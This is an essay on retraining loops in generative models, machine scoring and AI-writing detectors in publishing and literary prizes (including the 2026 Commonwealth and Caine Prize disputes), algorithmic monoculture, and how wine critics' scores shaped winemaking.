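*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a retraining loop that includes human work and selects from very many candidates settles at a single mix of outputs. When the number of candidates, K, is limited, the proof requires the human share to exceed (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two candidates and 75% for four. A loop with less human work might also settle, but nobody has proved it.

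Zhao and colleagues also show that including human work in the training data limits the effect of small errors in the scores. Without human work, two styles with equal scores would each stay at 50% of the output, but a lead of 0.01 points would bring one of them to 99% after about 460 rounds. If half of each training set were human work, the same lead would bring that style to only 50.25%.

Developers have to keep adding new human work, because an old collection is not enough to preserve variety. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when developers keep the original human data and add each round of selected output to it. It proves that variety still shrinks to nothing, although slowly, when the data follow a bell curve and selection favours a single target. The original data make up half of the training set after one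 round but only an eleventh after ten.

In the two-style example, keeping everything would hold the favoured style at 69% after ten rounds instead of 98%, but it would still eventually take over. Once the other style is rare, the total number of rounds must grow about eightfold each time its share halves, an example of the power-law decline that Qiao and colleagues describe.

The CIFAR-10 experiments support including human data in training. When two-thirds of each training set was real photographs, the mix of classes stayed roughly even, while the average score rose and then levelled off. However, Wei and Zhang (2025) show in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* that adding real data may not be enough to keep the generator in line with users' taste if people deliberately pick outputs that users dislike, perhaps on behalf of a rival company.

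### Selectors who want different things

Every selector described so far uses the same scores. Zhao and colleagues let raters differ, but in their model a rater's reaction to each candidate varies independently, so the differences average out. Without human work, the loop still ends with the works that have the highest average appeal.

Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, reached a different result when each pick followed one of two conflicting preferences, chosen at random. Suppose half of all picks come from people who favor glossy portraits enough to quadruple the odds of picking one, and half from people who favor sketches just as strongly. If 80% of a very large set of candidates are glossy, the first group's picks are 94% glossy and the second group's are 50% glossy. The next training set is 72% glossy, and the share keeps falling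 until the two styles are equally common.

The mix recovers because sketch lovers seek out sketches even when there are few, but they must see enough candidates to find one. With four candidates at a time, the glossy share would fall only from 80% to 77% in the first round, and with two it wouldn't fall at all.

A small minority can still lose its style. If sketch lovers made 30% of the picks, sketches would settle at about 17% of the output, but if they made less than 20%, sketches would disappear. With weaker preferences, which multiply the odds by only 1.5, sketch lovers would need to make more than 40% of the picks to keep sketches from disappearing.

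Falahati and colleagues prove a more general version for very many candidates. It requires that the two preferences have separate favourites, that the first generator produces both kinds, and that everything else loses share in each round. If one preference makes a share q of the picks, and the output settles, the final share of its favourites lies between

(q − κ₁) / (1 − κ₁) and q / (1 − κ₂).

The κ's measure leakage, or how much each preference still rewards the other's favourites. Both are 1/4 in the portrait example. As leakage approaches zero, the final share approaches q. The result then matches a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise in game theory. It is fair only to the two groups that do the picking, and a style that neither favours still disappears.

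The researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with several preferences, each for a different class of picture. The table shows Shannon entropy over the ten classes, which would be 2.30 if all were equally common. It also shows FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones (lower is better).

| Preferences used for selection | Entropy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 100.0 |
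| Two, making 30% and 70% of picks | 0.04 | 83.2 |
| Two, making 40% and 60% of picks | 0.79 | 80.2 |
| Two, making half of the picks each | 1.10 | 77.6 |
| Three, equally often | 1.36 | 64.2 |
| Five, equally often | 1.69 | 35.9 |

Balanced preferences preserved variety, but a 30/70 split lost almost as much variety as a single preference did. The better FID doesn't show that individual pictures improved, because FID compares whole sets of pictures, and a generator that produces only one class scores badly against a ten-class collection however good its pictures are.

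Two scorers that differ only slightly might preserve much less variety than the CIFAR-10 results suggest, because those results came from preferences for different classes of image, which are about as distinct as preferences can be. In a simpler test with points on a plane, the output kept both groups' favourites when these were far apart but collapsed towards a compromise when they were close together. The language model GPT-2 likewise kept a wider range of text lengths when its two target lengths were further apart.

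### Generators that learn from each other

A generator may also train on works from other generators, whose users have different tastes. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two generators that learn from each other's selected output. Both generators converge if training responds smoothly to changes in the data and each training set contains enough real data. Unlike in a loop with one generator, more selection can lower either generator's reward.

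To test this, the researchers trained two image generators on 25,000 real CIFAR-10 pictures each. Selectors preferred warm colours for one generator and cool colours for the other. In each round, half of the training images were real and half were selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images per round to the warm generator's training set, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%.

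The effect depended on which generator made the synthetic images. When at most 30% of the warm generator's synthetic images came from the cool one, adding more selected images made its output warmer, as intended. In a setting where a larger share came from the cool generator, the extra images lowered the warm generator's reward, while the cool generator's reward rose. When the cool generator took all its selected images from the warm one, adding images to the warm generator's training set tended to lower the cool generator's reward. When each generator strongly influenced the other, neither produced many images its own users would like, so there were few good ones to select.

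Selection backfired partly because many of the "selected" images came from a generator with the opposite taste. But it can also backfire when the selected images have more of the desired quality. Suppose the goal is warmer images, and the selected ones are one unit warmer than usual but one unit less sharp. The other generator might learn from the blurrier images and produce cooler ones, which then enter the first generator's training set. If, by the time both generators settle, the extra warmth has made the first generator's images 1 unit warmer and the lost sharpness has made them 1.2 units cooler, they end up 0.2 units cooler than before.

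Zhang and colleagues give a numerical example of such a reversal between a captioning model and an image generator. With their numbers, repeated retraining would keep driving the two models away from the stable point, but other numbers give the same reversal in models that do settle. In their simulation of two simpler models that settled, selection for one lowered the other's reward when each depended strongly on the other.

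Generators that train on one another's output can become more alike even when nobody selects that output. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analysed networks of such models in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*. Suppose one developer has only human-made sketches and another has only glossy portraits, and each takes half of its training data from the other's generator. The first developer's generator settles at 67% sketches and the second's at 33%. Each now produces a wider range of work, but the gap between them has shrunk from 100 percentage points to 33. Wei and colleagues found the same kind of effect in tests on CIFAR-10. They also proved that a network will settle at a stable point if it starts close enough to that point and the share of synthetic data is small enough.

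### A loop with no score and no retraining

Outputs can also become more alike without ratings or retraining. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt.

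The researchers chose 100 starting prompts that differed as much as possible. They ran each for 100 rounds at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, making 700 runs in all. One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents, moved on to people in a library, and ended with a luxurious room decorated in red.

The final descriptions fell into 12 groups:

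- sports and action
- formal interiors
- lighthouses by the sea
- cities at night
- Gothic cathedrals
- pompous interior design
- industrial and vintage scenes
- rustic buildings
- domestic scenes and food
- palaces
- villages and countryside
- dramatic landscapes and animals

Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". Increasing the randomness made the descriptions change more between rounds, but the loop still drifted towards similar scenes. The overlap between runs matters more than the exact number of groups, because the clustering method would have divided any set of descriptions into groups, and some of the groups are broad.

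The same pattern appeared in every pairing of four image generators with four describing models, with 40 runs per pair. The describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how quickly the content drifted, and the image generator for only 0.2%. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the loop sometimes switched suddenly from one generic motif to another, according to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*. Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training images, which reflect what people tend to photograph.

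The task itself probably caused some of the drift. A 50-word description leaves out most of a picture, and the instructions asked for "vivid, artistic terms", which may have encouraged dramatic scenery. People who pass stories or pictures along a chain also simplify them towards what they already know. Hintze and colleagues point out that human drawings stay more varied when the people in the chain can respond to each other, which the models in this loop couldn't do.

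Elgammal (2026) concludes in *‘Visual elevator music’* that sameness begins before any retraining, and that retraining would only amplify it. The experiment supports this insofar as the loop used no scores. But developers had used aesthetic scores to filter the training images for earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, so ratings may have influenced some of these generators before the loop began.

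### Invention, boredom and filtering

The selection models leave out several things that could change these results, including human invention. In a loop without human work, a style that the first generator can't produce never appears, because selection only changes the proportions of what already exists. Even in the versions with fresh human work, the mix of styles that people make never changes.

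Suppose instead that 2% of the human work is in a new style and the rest is still split evenly between the two old ones. Human work makes up half of each training set, and each round of selection doubles the new style's odds relative to the favoured old one. The new style settles at about 18% of the generator's output. Selection can therefore spread a new style if the selectors recognise its merits, though a scorer trained on older work might not.

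Human makers might also copy what the generator produces. If their work always matched the generator's current mix of styles, it would no longer limit the favoured style, which would take over even if half of every training set were human-made.

The models also leave out audiences that tire of repetition. If people's preference for a style weakened as it spread and vanished when it made up 75% of the output, the style's share would stop rising there. If people instead grew fonder of whatever they saw most, its share would rise faster. Elgammal notes that artists and subcultures have always found ways to resist homogenization, and some of them may avoid a style because it has become common.

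Developers can also filter the works users select before training on them, by excluding generated works or removing near-duplicates, and can replace the scorer between versions. In the two-style example, if one round multiplies one style's odds by 1.5 and the next does the same for the other style, both return to their original odds. Replacing the scorer helps in this way only if the new one gives high ratings to different works, which is less likely if both were trained on the same people's ratings.

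## Machine scores at publishers, studios and prizes

Some companies score scripts, songs and manuscripts before they reach an audience. The scores help decide which works get made or published, so the evidence is about selection, not audiences' taste. Outsiders know little about how accurate these scores are. They know more about AI detectors, which some publishers now run on manuscripts and which set off a series of public disputes in 2026.

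### Forecasts for scripts and songs

Film studios have bought revenue forecasts to inform their decisions. In January 2020 Warner Bros. signed a deal with Cinelytic, a Los Angeles company whose software estimates a film's revenue from facts such as its cast, genre and budget. A studio can swap one actor for another and see how the estimate changes. The company said people would still make the creative decisions.

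ScriptBook, a Belgian company, analysed the screenplays themselves. Its founder, Nadira Azermai, said in 2018 that the company had run its software on 62 films Sony had already released, and that the software would have warned against 22 of the 32 (69%) that lost money. A program that rejected 69% of all scripts at random would catch about as many, so the claim means little unless we also know how many of the 30 profitable films the software would have rejected. A company that tests its software on old films can also adjust it until the results look good. Forecasts given to a third party before the films' release would be much better evidence.

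Tencent Music has described its own prediction model for songs, but that description isn't a test of the model. In an early independent test in 2008, François Pachet and Pierre Roy looked for signs of popularity in the features of about 32,000 songs and concluded that "hit song science" was not yet a science. Newer models extract far more from a recording, so this result doesn't settle what they can do now. But chance affected which songs became popular in the Music Lab experiments, which suggests a limit on prediction that better models won't remove.

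### Who decides about a manuscript

| System | User | What it estimates | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinelytic | Warner Bros. | A film's revenue | Which films to make |
| Tencent Music's model | Tencent Music | A track's market potential | Unclear |
| Story DNA | Wattpad | Resemblance to past hits and classics | The winners, from the program's selection |
| Manuscript AI | Sold to publishers | Sales and reader ratings | Up to each publisher |
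| Storywise | Angry Robot, which dropped the plan | A grade for each submission | The publisher never put this into practice |

Companies usually describe their scores as advice to staff, but that is accurate only if staff also consider the works with low scores. Wattpad's staff chose the winners of its 2018 competition, but spending ten minutes on each of the 362,000 entries would have taken about 60,000 hours, or a year's work for 30 people. So the scores served as advice on the entries the program passed to staff, and the program in effect rejected most of the others.

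None of these companies seems to have published an outside test of accuracy. Such a test would be hard to run on ordinary business records, because a publisher learns how a book sells only by publishing it. Suppose a model gives high scores to 100 manuscripts, and 60 of them sell well. If 60% of the low-scoring manuscripts would have sold equally well, the scores did not help predict sales. To check this, a publisher would have to publish some low-scoring manuscripts chosen at random, or at least ask editors to read a sample of them without seeing the scores. Language-model judges agree only weakly with readers of short fiction, which is a reason to run that check before relying on a score.

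By late 2026, staff at large publishers were using language models for many tasks, but there was little sign that the models were choosing books. Bot Mutiny's *HarperCollins, Simon & Schuster and Hachette Staff Say Publishers Quietly Use AI* (2026) summarises WIRED's interviews with more than two dozen publishing workers, who described using the models for publicity copy, cover art and emails to literary agents. Agents suspected that some editors were also using AI to write rejection letters, and employees at three publishers believed they were right, though those editors may still have read the books.

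HarperCollins's lawyers told editors not to paste full manuscripts into an open AI tool, according to one worker, and one agent has added a contract clause that forbids running a client's work through a language model. Macmillan has been trying to introduce Google's Gemini, but according to The A.V. Club's *Read This*, it said its leadership had not directed staff to use it for any part of the publishing process, including judging agents' submission letters. That statement does not rule out employees using it on their own initiative.

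Publishers have been more open about AI detectors. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, writes that Penguin Random House has said it uses AI detection, and that most agents and publishers who check manuscripts use a detector called Pangram. The machine score most likely to stop a novel at a large publisher in late 2026 may therefore be a detector score rather than a quality rating.

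### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Pangram checks a text passage by passage, so it may mark one chapter as human and the next as machine-written. A good text can still get a high AI score, as the winner of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize did.

The prize is for unpublished fiction, and its judges don't know who wrote the entries. In May 2026 the magazine Granta published the stories of the five regional winners. Readers soon claimed that a language model had written "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. According to Scroll.in, a research scientist at Pangram said that three of the five stories seemed partly or wholly machine-written, and that none of those from before 2025 did. One of the three was by the Indian writer Sharon Aruparayil. In The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*, she said that her story "had only human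 hands and eyes on it" and that she refuses to use AI in her writing.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had used neither detectors nor AI judges. Its director-general said that giving unpublished work to a detector would raise concerns about consent and ownership (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*). The foundation then spent a month interviewing the regional winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, still without a detector. In June, it announced that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories" (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*).

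Nazir later won the overall prize, from 7,806 entries. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reposts a Daily Star account in which he said the story came from childhood memories. He said he wrote six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone and refining each line before going on, because he could see only a few lines at a time. Louise Doughty, the chair of the judges, called the story original, poetic and deeply moving.

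Granta had by then ended its partnership with the prize. The foundation stood by its finding but delayed opening the 2027 competition until January while it reviewed the rules, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* (2026).

### The Caine Prize

In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", about a father who spends his family's money on exotic fish. Days later The Atlantic published an article suggesting that the story was AI-generated. According to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026), the article said that Pangram had flagged the whole story except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic crisis.

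The prize's organisers interviewed the author, the judges and the journal that first published the story, and hired an independent forensic investigator to examine the drafts. The investigator found four Word documents that represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. On 11 November, the Caine Prize announced on its *Press* page that the review had found "no evidence" of generative AI and that the award stood. It added that detectors alone are not a reliable way to determine authorship. From 2027, publishers will have to make a declaration about AI for each story they submit, and shortlisted writers will have to make one too.

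The Atlantic defended its article to NPR, according to *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). It argued that Pangram had rated this story almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners 100% human, so the public had an interest in knowing the rating might be correct. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still trust the Pangram score over the review.

The writers involved in the year's prize disputes were all nonwhite. The chair of the Caine Prize, Ellah Wakatama, told NPR that this reflected racism. A 2023 Stanford study found that many detectors wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers, but it predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. An accurate detector can still produce unequal results if people use it more on some writers than others. Suppose it wrongly flags one human-written story in a thousand, whoever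 wrote it. If readers scan 5,000 such stories by African writers and 500 by British ones, they would wrongly accuse about five African writers and probably no British ones.

### "Wild Horse Country"

One publisher's detector score led to the withdrawal of Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's debut novel, "Wild Horse Country". Her agent, Sara O'Keefe, had checked portions of the book with two detectors, from Grammarly and Winston, and both rated the text human. In November 2026 a British publisher ran Pangram on the book and got a different result. O'Keefe stopped representing the author the same day, suspended every deal and promised to undo those already agreed, in a letter that Schmidt reproduced.

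Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the deals included a two-book offer from the German publisher Ullstein and offers from the Netherlands and Italy. Nothing in the letter suggests any of these publishers had found fault with the book.

O'Connor Mertens denies using a language model to write her prose, though she says she used Grammarly for grammar, punctuation and formatting. She had shown her agent eleven drafts and a notebook of plans. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026), she says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show that she wrote the novel herself. There has been no public review like those the two prizes carried out.

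Friedman doubts that such material could settle the matter either way. A writer can put her notes and early chapters into a language model and have it fix the plot, write an ending and revise the prose, which would leave many drafts. Drafts can also count against an author. The Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien denied using AI after an anonymous account on X posted a Pangram result for his book, and his Canadian and French publishers at first stood by him (Stargardter and Cheng, 2026, *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI*). Friedman writes that the Canadian publisher later dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of the manuscript.

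### How much a flag proves

The chance that a machine wrote a flagged story depends on the detector's error rates and on how common machine-written entries are. If a share a of entries are machine-written, and the detector flags a share s of those and a share f of human ones, then the chance is

a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·f).

The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of machine-written stories. The figures are illustrative and are not measurements of Pangram.

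| Share of entries that are machine-written | If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human stories | If it wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |

If a prize received 7,806 entries made by people, a detector would wrongly flag about 78 of them at a 1% error rate and about 8 at a 0.1% rate. Even a very good detector will therefore lead to some false accusations if enough organisations use it on everything they receive.

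The Atlantic's comparison with earlier winners is useful evidence, but 25 stories are too few to establish a low error rate, and larger tests carry more weight. A detector that wrongly flagged 11% of human stories would still clear 25 in a row about one time in twenty. Published stories from earlier years may also be easier to recognise as human if the detector's developers trained it on similar texts. Friedman argues that people who call Pangram inaccurate are often thinking of older tools, the free version or very short passages. She also notes that the company says it would rather miss machine-written text than flag human text. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, still warns against accusing anyone on a detector's result alone.

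Forensic reviews can also be fooled, since a writer can type out a model's text by hand and create a convincing editing history. But detectors tend to go wrong for different reasons, such as being misled by a writer's style. Agreement between a detector and a review would therefore be more informative than a second scan with the same detector.

### Do writers change their prose?

Writers who fear being falsely accused of using AI have a reason to avoid whatever looks like AI. NPR mentions online videos and articles that list supposed signs, such as em dashes, the word "delve" and sentences of the form "it's not about X, it's about Y". A writer who has always liked em dashes might now cut them. If many did, detectors would be changing how people write, even though they don't measure quality.

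There is plenty of evidence that writers fear being accused of using AI, but none so far that they have changed their prose in response. *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a WIRED report on the aftermath of "Shy Girl", a horror novel that the publisher Hachette withdrew. The AI detector Pangram had estimated that AI wrote about 78% of it. The author, Mia Ballard, denied writing it with AI and said that an editor had used AI to revise an earlier, self-published version. The novelist Andrea Bartz told WIRED that when the case broke, she immediately foresaw a witch hunt.

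According to the same report, writers can now document their work with products such as Workings, Blindproof and Human Ink, which record their keystrokes and revisions. Some also add a timestamp or a digital fingerprint to each draft. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, points out that someone could still type in a model's text word by word or use a program that imitates typing. Friedman advises writers not to create records they wouldn't otherwise have kept, because she doesn't think it will help.

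Researchers could test whether prose is changing by comparing each writer's use of the supposed signs of AI writing before and after the 2026 disputes. They would also need a comparison group, such as self-published authors who never face a detector, because fashions in punctuation change anyway.

A detector could also change what readers see even if writers changed nothing. If it wrongly flags one style of human prose more often than others, publishers that rely on it will publish less of that style. Language-model judges often favour machine-written stories. A publisher that used both tools would need prose that the judge rates highly and the detector doesn't flag as machine-written, and little prose might meet both conditions.

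### Ten publishers and one judge

A single publisher's mistake matters less if the author can try another. Suppose that ten publishers each accept 20% of manuscripts. If they decide independently, the chance that a manuscript of average appeal gets at least one offer is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

If all ten publishers follow the same model, they accept or reject a manuscript together, so it has a 20% chance of getting any offers. The expected number of offers is two whether they share a model or decide independently. But a manuscript that gets any offers gets 2.2 on average when publishers decide independently and ten when they share a model. With ten offers, the author can hold an auction.

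This matters even if not all publishers follow the model. The table also includes a case in which one model discards half of all manuscripts, and each publisher's editors then independently accept 40% of the rest.

| How the ten publishers decide | Chance of at least one offer | Expected number of offers |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 89% | 2 |
| Five share a model and five decide alone | 74% | 2 |
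| One model discards half, then editors decide independently | 50% | 2 |
| All share a model | 20% | 2 |

In the third case, human editors choose every book, and each publisher could truthfully say so, but the shared filter removes half of all manuscripts before any editor sees them.

These figures count offers, not published books. Only one publisher can win each book, so a publisher that loses an auction may go further down the model's list until it has filled its catalogue. The ten publishers might then publish as many books as before, but the shared model's ranking would still determine which ones, and a manuscript near the bottom would have no better chance at another publisher.

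### Why publishers might choose a shared judge anyway

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lead to worse choices overall even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two employers hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with the shared algorithm or with its own evaluator. They then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

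The same reasoning applies to publishers. Suppose two publishers each want one of three manuscripts, one excellent and two equally poor. A publisher's own reader ranks the excellent one first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. A shared model ranks it first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. If the readers make mistakes independently of one another, the chances of acquiring the excellent manuscript are as follows.

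| Ranking used | Publisher A | Publisher B | Either publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own readers | 44.5% | 44.5% | 89% |
| A uses the model, B its own reader | 50.5% | 40.9% | 91% |
| Both use the model | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Publisher A gains by adopting the model. Publisher B then does better by adopting it too, but both end up worse off than before either used it. When the model wrongly ranks a poor manuscript first, the publisher that chooses second now uses the same ranking, whereas its own reader would often have spotted the mistake. The best overall result in this example comes when only one publisher uses the model, but neither would want to be the one without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper cites a similar paradox in road traffic, where opening a new road can slow everyone's journey because each driver has a reason to take it.

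The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that such losses may usually be small. The paper studies a hiring market in which employers receive advice, and proves a limit on how much self-interested choices can reduce the total value of the matches. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets, but it doesn't settle the question for other models of monoculture.

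A small total loss can still fall heavily on a few people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures this concentration by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were independent. For the ten publishers, the ratio is 1 if they decide independently and 0.8 / 0.8¹⁰, or about 7.5, if they share one judge. In the paper's experiments on standard fairness datasets, models that shared training data reliably produced more repeated failures for the same individuals. Readers might hardly notice a fall of a few points in the average quality of new novels, but an author whom every publisher turns down loses the chance of a career.

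### Would different models make the same mistakes?

Publishers that buy tools from different companies may still not get independent judgments if the tools tend to be wrong about the same books. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task that involved screening job applicants' CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would match only a third of the time.

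Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A publisher therefore can't assume that paying a different supplier gets it an independent opinion. Publishers wouldn't necessarily be safer with less accurate models, since those make more mistakes.

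The correlation may partly come from post-training, the stage of model development that includes preference tuning. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) examined language models as judges of job applicants and found evidence that post-training can make different models' biases more alike, particularly about age. The study warns that testing each model separately would miss this problem. A slight bias might look acceptable in one model, but if every firm's model shares it, an applicant can't avoid it by applying elsewhere.

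None of these studies used novels, and most used CVs or questions with right answers. The closest evidence for literature is that having three language models vote did not improve their judgments of short Persian texts. This would be expected if the models tended to make the same mistakes.

AI detectors are probably the closest thing publishing has to a shared judge, because so many agents and publishers use Pangram. Independent opinions help a writer when she needs only one publisher to say yes, but they hurt her if one accusation of AI use is enough to frighten everyone away. Suppose each of ten publishers uses a different detector that wrongly flags 1% of human manuscripts, and the detectors' errors are unrelated. An innocent author would then have a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 1% if all ten used the same detector. "Wild Horse Country" passed two detectors and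 failed one, and that failure determined what happened to it in every country.

If each publisher instead kept its results private and relied only on its own detector, ten different detectors would be far safer for the author than one, because all ten would have to flag her wrongly before she ran out of publishers. The harm from false flags therefore depends on both how often they happen and how far news of them spreads.

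### Human gatekeepers also agree with each other

In practice, the ten publishers would not be fully independent. Editors read the same trade press, know the same agents and chase the same trends. They may also share habits that come from the job itself. Kejera, a writer on the Commonwealth prize's 2020 shortlist, read every winner since 2012 and noticed that most reach their main point within two paragraphs (*Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, 2026). Kejera thinks this is because first readers at magazines and prizes, often volunteers, have to get through hundreds of stories quickly and so come to prefer ones they can size up fast. Kejera otherwise found the winners varied and rejects the charge that they follow a formula.

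Shared fashions reduce an author's chances, but by less than a shared model would. Suppose half of all manuscripts fit the current fashion, and each of the ten publishers accepts 35% of those and 5% of the rest. Each publisher still accepts 20% of manuscripts overall, but the average author's chance of at least one offer falls from 89% to 69%. An unfashionable manuscript has a 40% chance of an offer, because editors occasionally make exceptions and make them for different manuscripts. If one model made all the decisions, every publisher would make the same exceptions, and an unfashionable manuscript would have only a 5% chance.

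Some evidence from hiring suggests that people's biases vary more than a shared model's would. *Monocultural Biases* cites research by Kline and co-workers in which discrimination differed from firm to firm. It is unclear whether publishers differ as much, and every agent may turn away an author for lacking the right contacts.

The strongest argument for machines is that they can read everything. A publisher that receives thousands of manuscripts may glance at most of them or not look at them at all, and many large publishers consider only books that come through agents. Suppose each of the ten publishers accepts 20% of the manuscripts it reads properly. If each reads a quarter of its submissions, an average manuscript has a 5% chance at each publisher and a 40% chance of being accepted by at least one, still twice the 20% chance under one shared judge that reads everything. If each reads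 fewer than about one in nine, the shared judge gives the average author better odds.

The comparison is therefore closer than the original 89% and 20% suggest, and for writers without agents the machine might well be an improvement. The Commonwealth prize shows that people can read on a large scale if an organisation is willing to pay for it or find volunteers. Farook says its readers read every story carefully before the judges saw the longlist, and at least seven people read each winner.

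Publishers could also screen every manuscript with a model but let editors overrule some of its rejections. Suppose all ten use the same model, but each also has an editor read a random 5% of the manuscripts the model rejects and accept a fifth of those. A rejected manuscript would then have a 9.6% chance of an offer, and the average author's overall chance would rise from 20% to 28%. Each publisher would have to read only about four extra manuscripts for every hundred it received, and the ones its editors accepted would be its first real evidence of what the model had been missing.

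## Makers who aim at a known score: wine, film and song

The feedback loop can change culture only if makers respond to the score. Winemakers, film studios and musicians have worked for decades under ratings, prizes and playlists that could decide their income, so they are a better place to look for that response than AI quality ratings, which have a short history. Most of the judges were people, although one company used a statistical model to predict what critics would say.

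### What a Parker score was worth

The American critic Robert Parker scored wines from 50 to 100 in his journal, The Wine Advocate, and was for years the most influential wine critic in the world. Each spring he tasted Bordeaux wines that were still in the barrel, and the châteaux set their opening prices over the following weeks and months. In 2003 he didn't come until the end of the summer, so the châteaux set their prices without his scores.

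Hadj Ali, Lecocq and Visser (2007), in *The Impact of Gurus*, used Parker's absence in 2003 to estimate how much his scores affected prices. They compared the opening prices of 233 châteaux in 2002 and 2003. Parker had scored wines from 158 of them in the spring of 2002. If his scores had raised prices, the prices of those wines should have fallen in 2003 relative to the wines he hadn't scored. By this estimate, his scores added an average of €2.80 a bottle, when the average bottle in the sample cost about €19. The effect was largest in Pomerol, a district whose wines Parker particularly liked, and higher scores added much more than lower ones.

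The estimate assumes that, without any scores, both groups' prices would have changed by the same amount. That may not be quite right, because average prices fell by 18% between the two years, and the same percentage fall takes more euros off an expensive wine than a cheap one. If Parker tended to score the more expensive wines, the €2.80 could be too high.

Estimates of how much one extra point adds to a wine's price vary widely, partly because better wines tend to get higher scores and higher prices even if nobody reads the critic. According to Hadj Ali and colleagues, Dubois and Nauges estimated the effect on opening prices at 3.95% per point before allowing for the wine's quality and 1.38% afterwards. At 1.38%, ten extra points would raise the price by about 15%. Jones and Storchmann found an average effect of 7% per point on auction prices for 21 prestigious wines, which would nearly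 double the price over ten points.

Winemakers therefore had a financial reason to care what Parker liked. But the 2003 episode can't show whether they changed their wine to suit him, since the châteaux had made the 2002 vintage before they knew he would miss the spring tasting.

### Selling advice on how to score higher

Some wineries openly aimed at critics' scores. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wine Reviews Are Ripe for Debate* (2003), the owner of Fetzer Vineyards paid its winemakers bonuses based partly on their scores in publications such as Wine Spectator and The Wine Advocate. Dennis Martin, Fetzer's director of winemaking, said he didn't have particular critics in mind for every batch, but he did ask himself how to get better scores for some wines, especially those priced above $30.

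Other people sold advice on what the critics wanted. Patrick Rooney and Eva Simonsson went through more than 30,000 Wine Spectator reviews and listed the flavours that appeared most often in the high-scoring ones. They found that James Laube, the magazine's California critic, tended to score Chardonnays higher when he tasted pear, fig and melon in them. Their $495 report sold well. Laube replied that his scores also depended on qualities a winemaker can't easily copy, such as complexity and texture.

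Enologix, a California company founded in 1989, predicted critics' scores from the chemistry of wine. It measured compounds such as tannins in a client's grapes and wine and compared them with a database of other wines. It could make a prediction while the grapes were still growing, so a winery could change its harvest date or blend in response. This was an early system similar to an AI quality rating, designed for makers to use before the work was finished. In Vinography's *Enologix* (2017), one client, the winemaker Sam Spencer, said that he had sent wines to Parker in 2000, that they "got panned", and that he hadn't understood why.

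Enologix has claimed that it can predict critics' average score to within 2.5 points 95% of the time, and to within 1.5 points 80% of the time. For comparison, the 158 scores that Parker gave Bordeaux wines in 2002 had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing the average for every one of those wines would be right to within 2.5 points about 70% of the time and to within 1.5 points about 46% of the time. Enologix's claimed accuracy is clearly better than that, but less remarkable than it sounds. Californian scores may vary more or less than these, and outsiders can't check the claim because the company keeps its methods secret.

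Leo McCloskey, the company's president, also said that clients' wines rose an average of five points in the most influential rankings. This is weak evidence that the advice worked, because wineries are most likely to look for help after a bad score. If a wine that usually gets 88 gets 84 one year, its next score will probably be about four points higher even if the winemaker changes nothing. A fair test would compare clients with wineries that had equally bad scores but did not hire Enologix.

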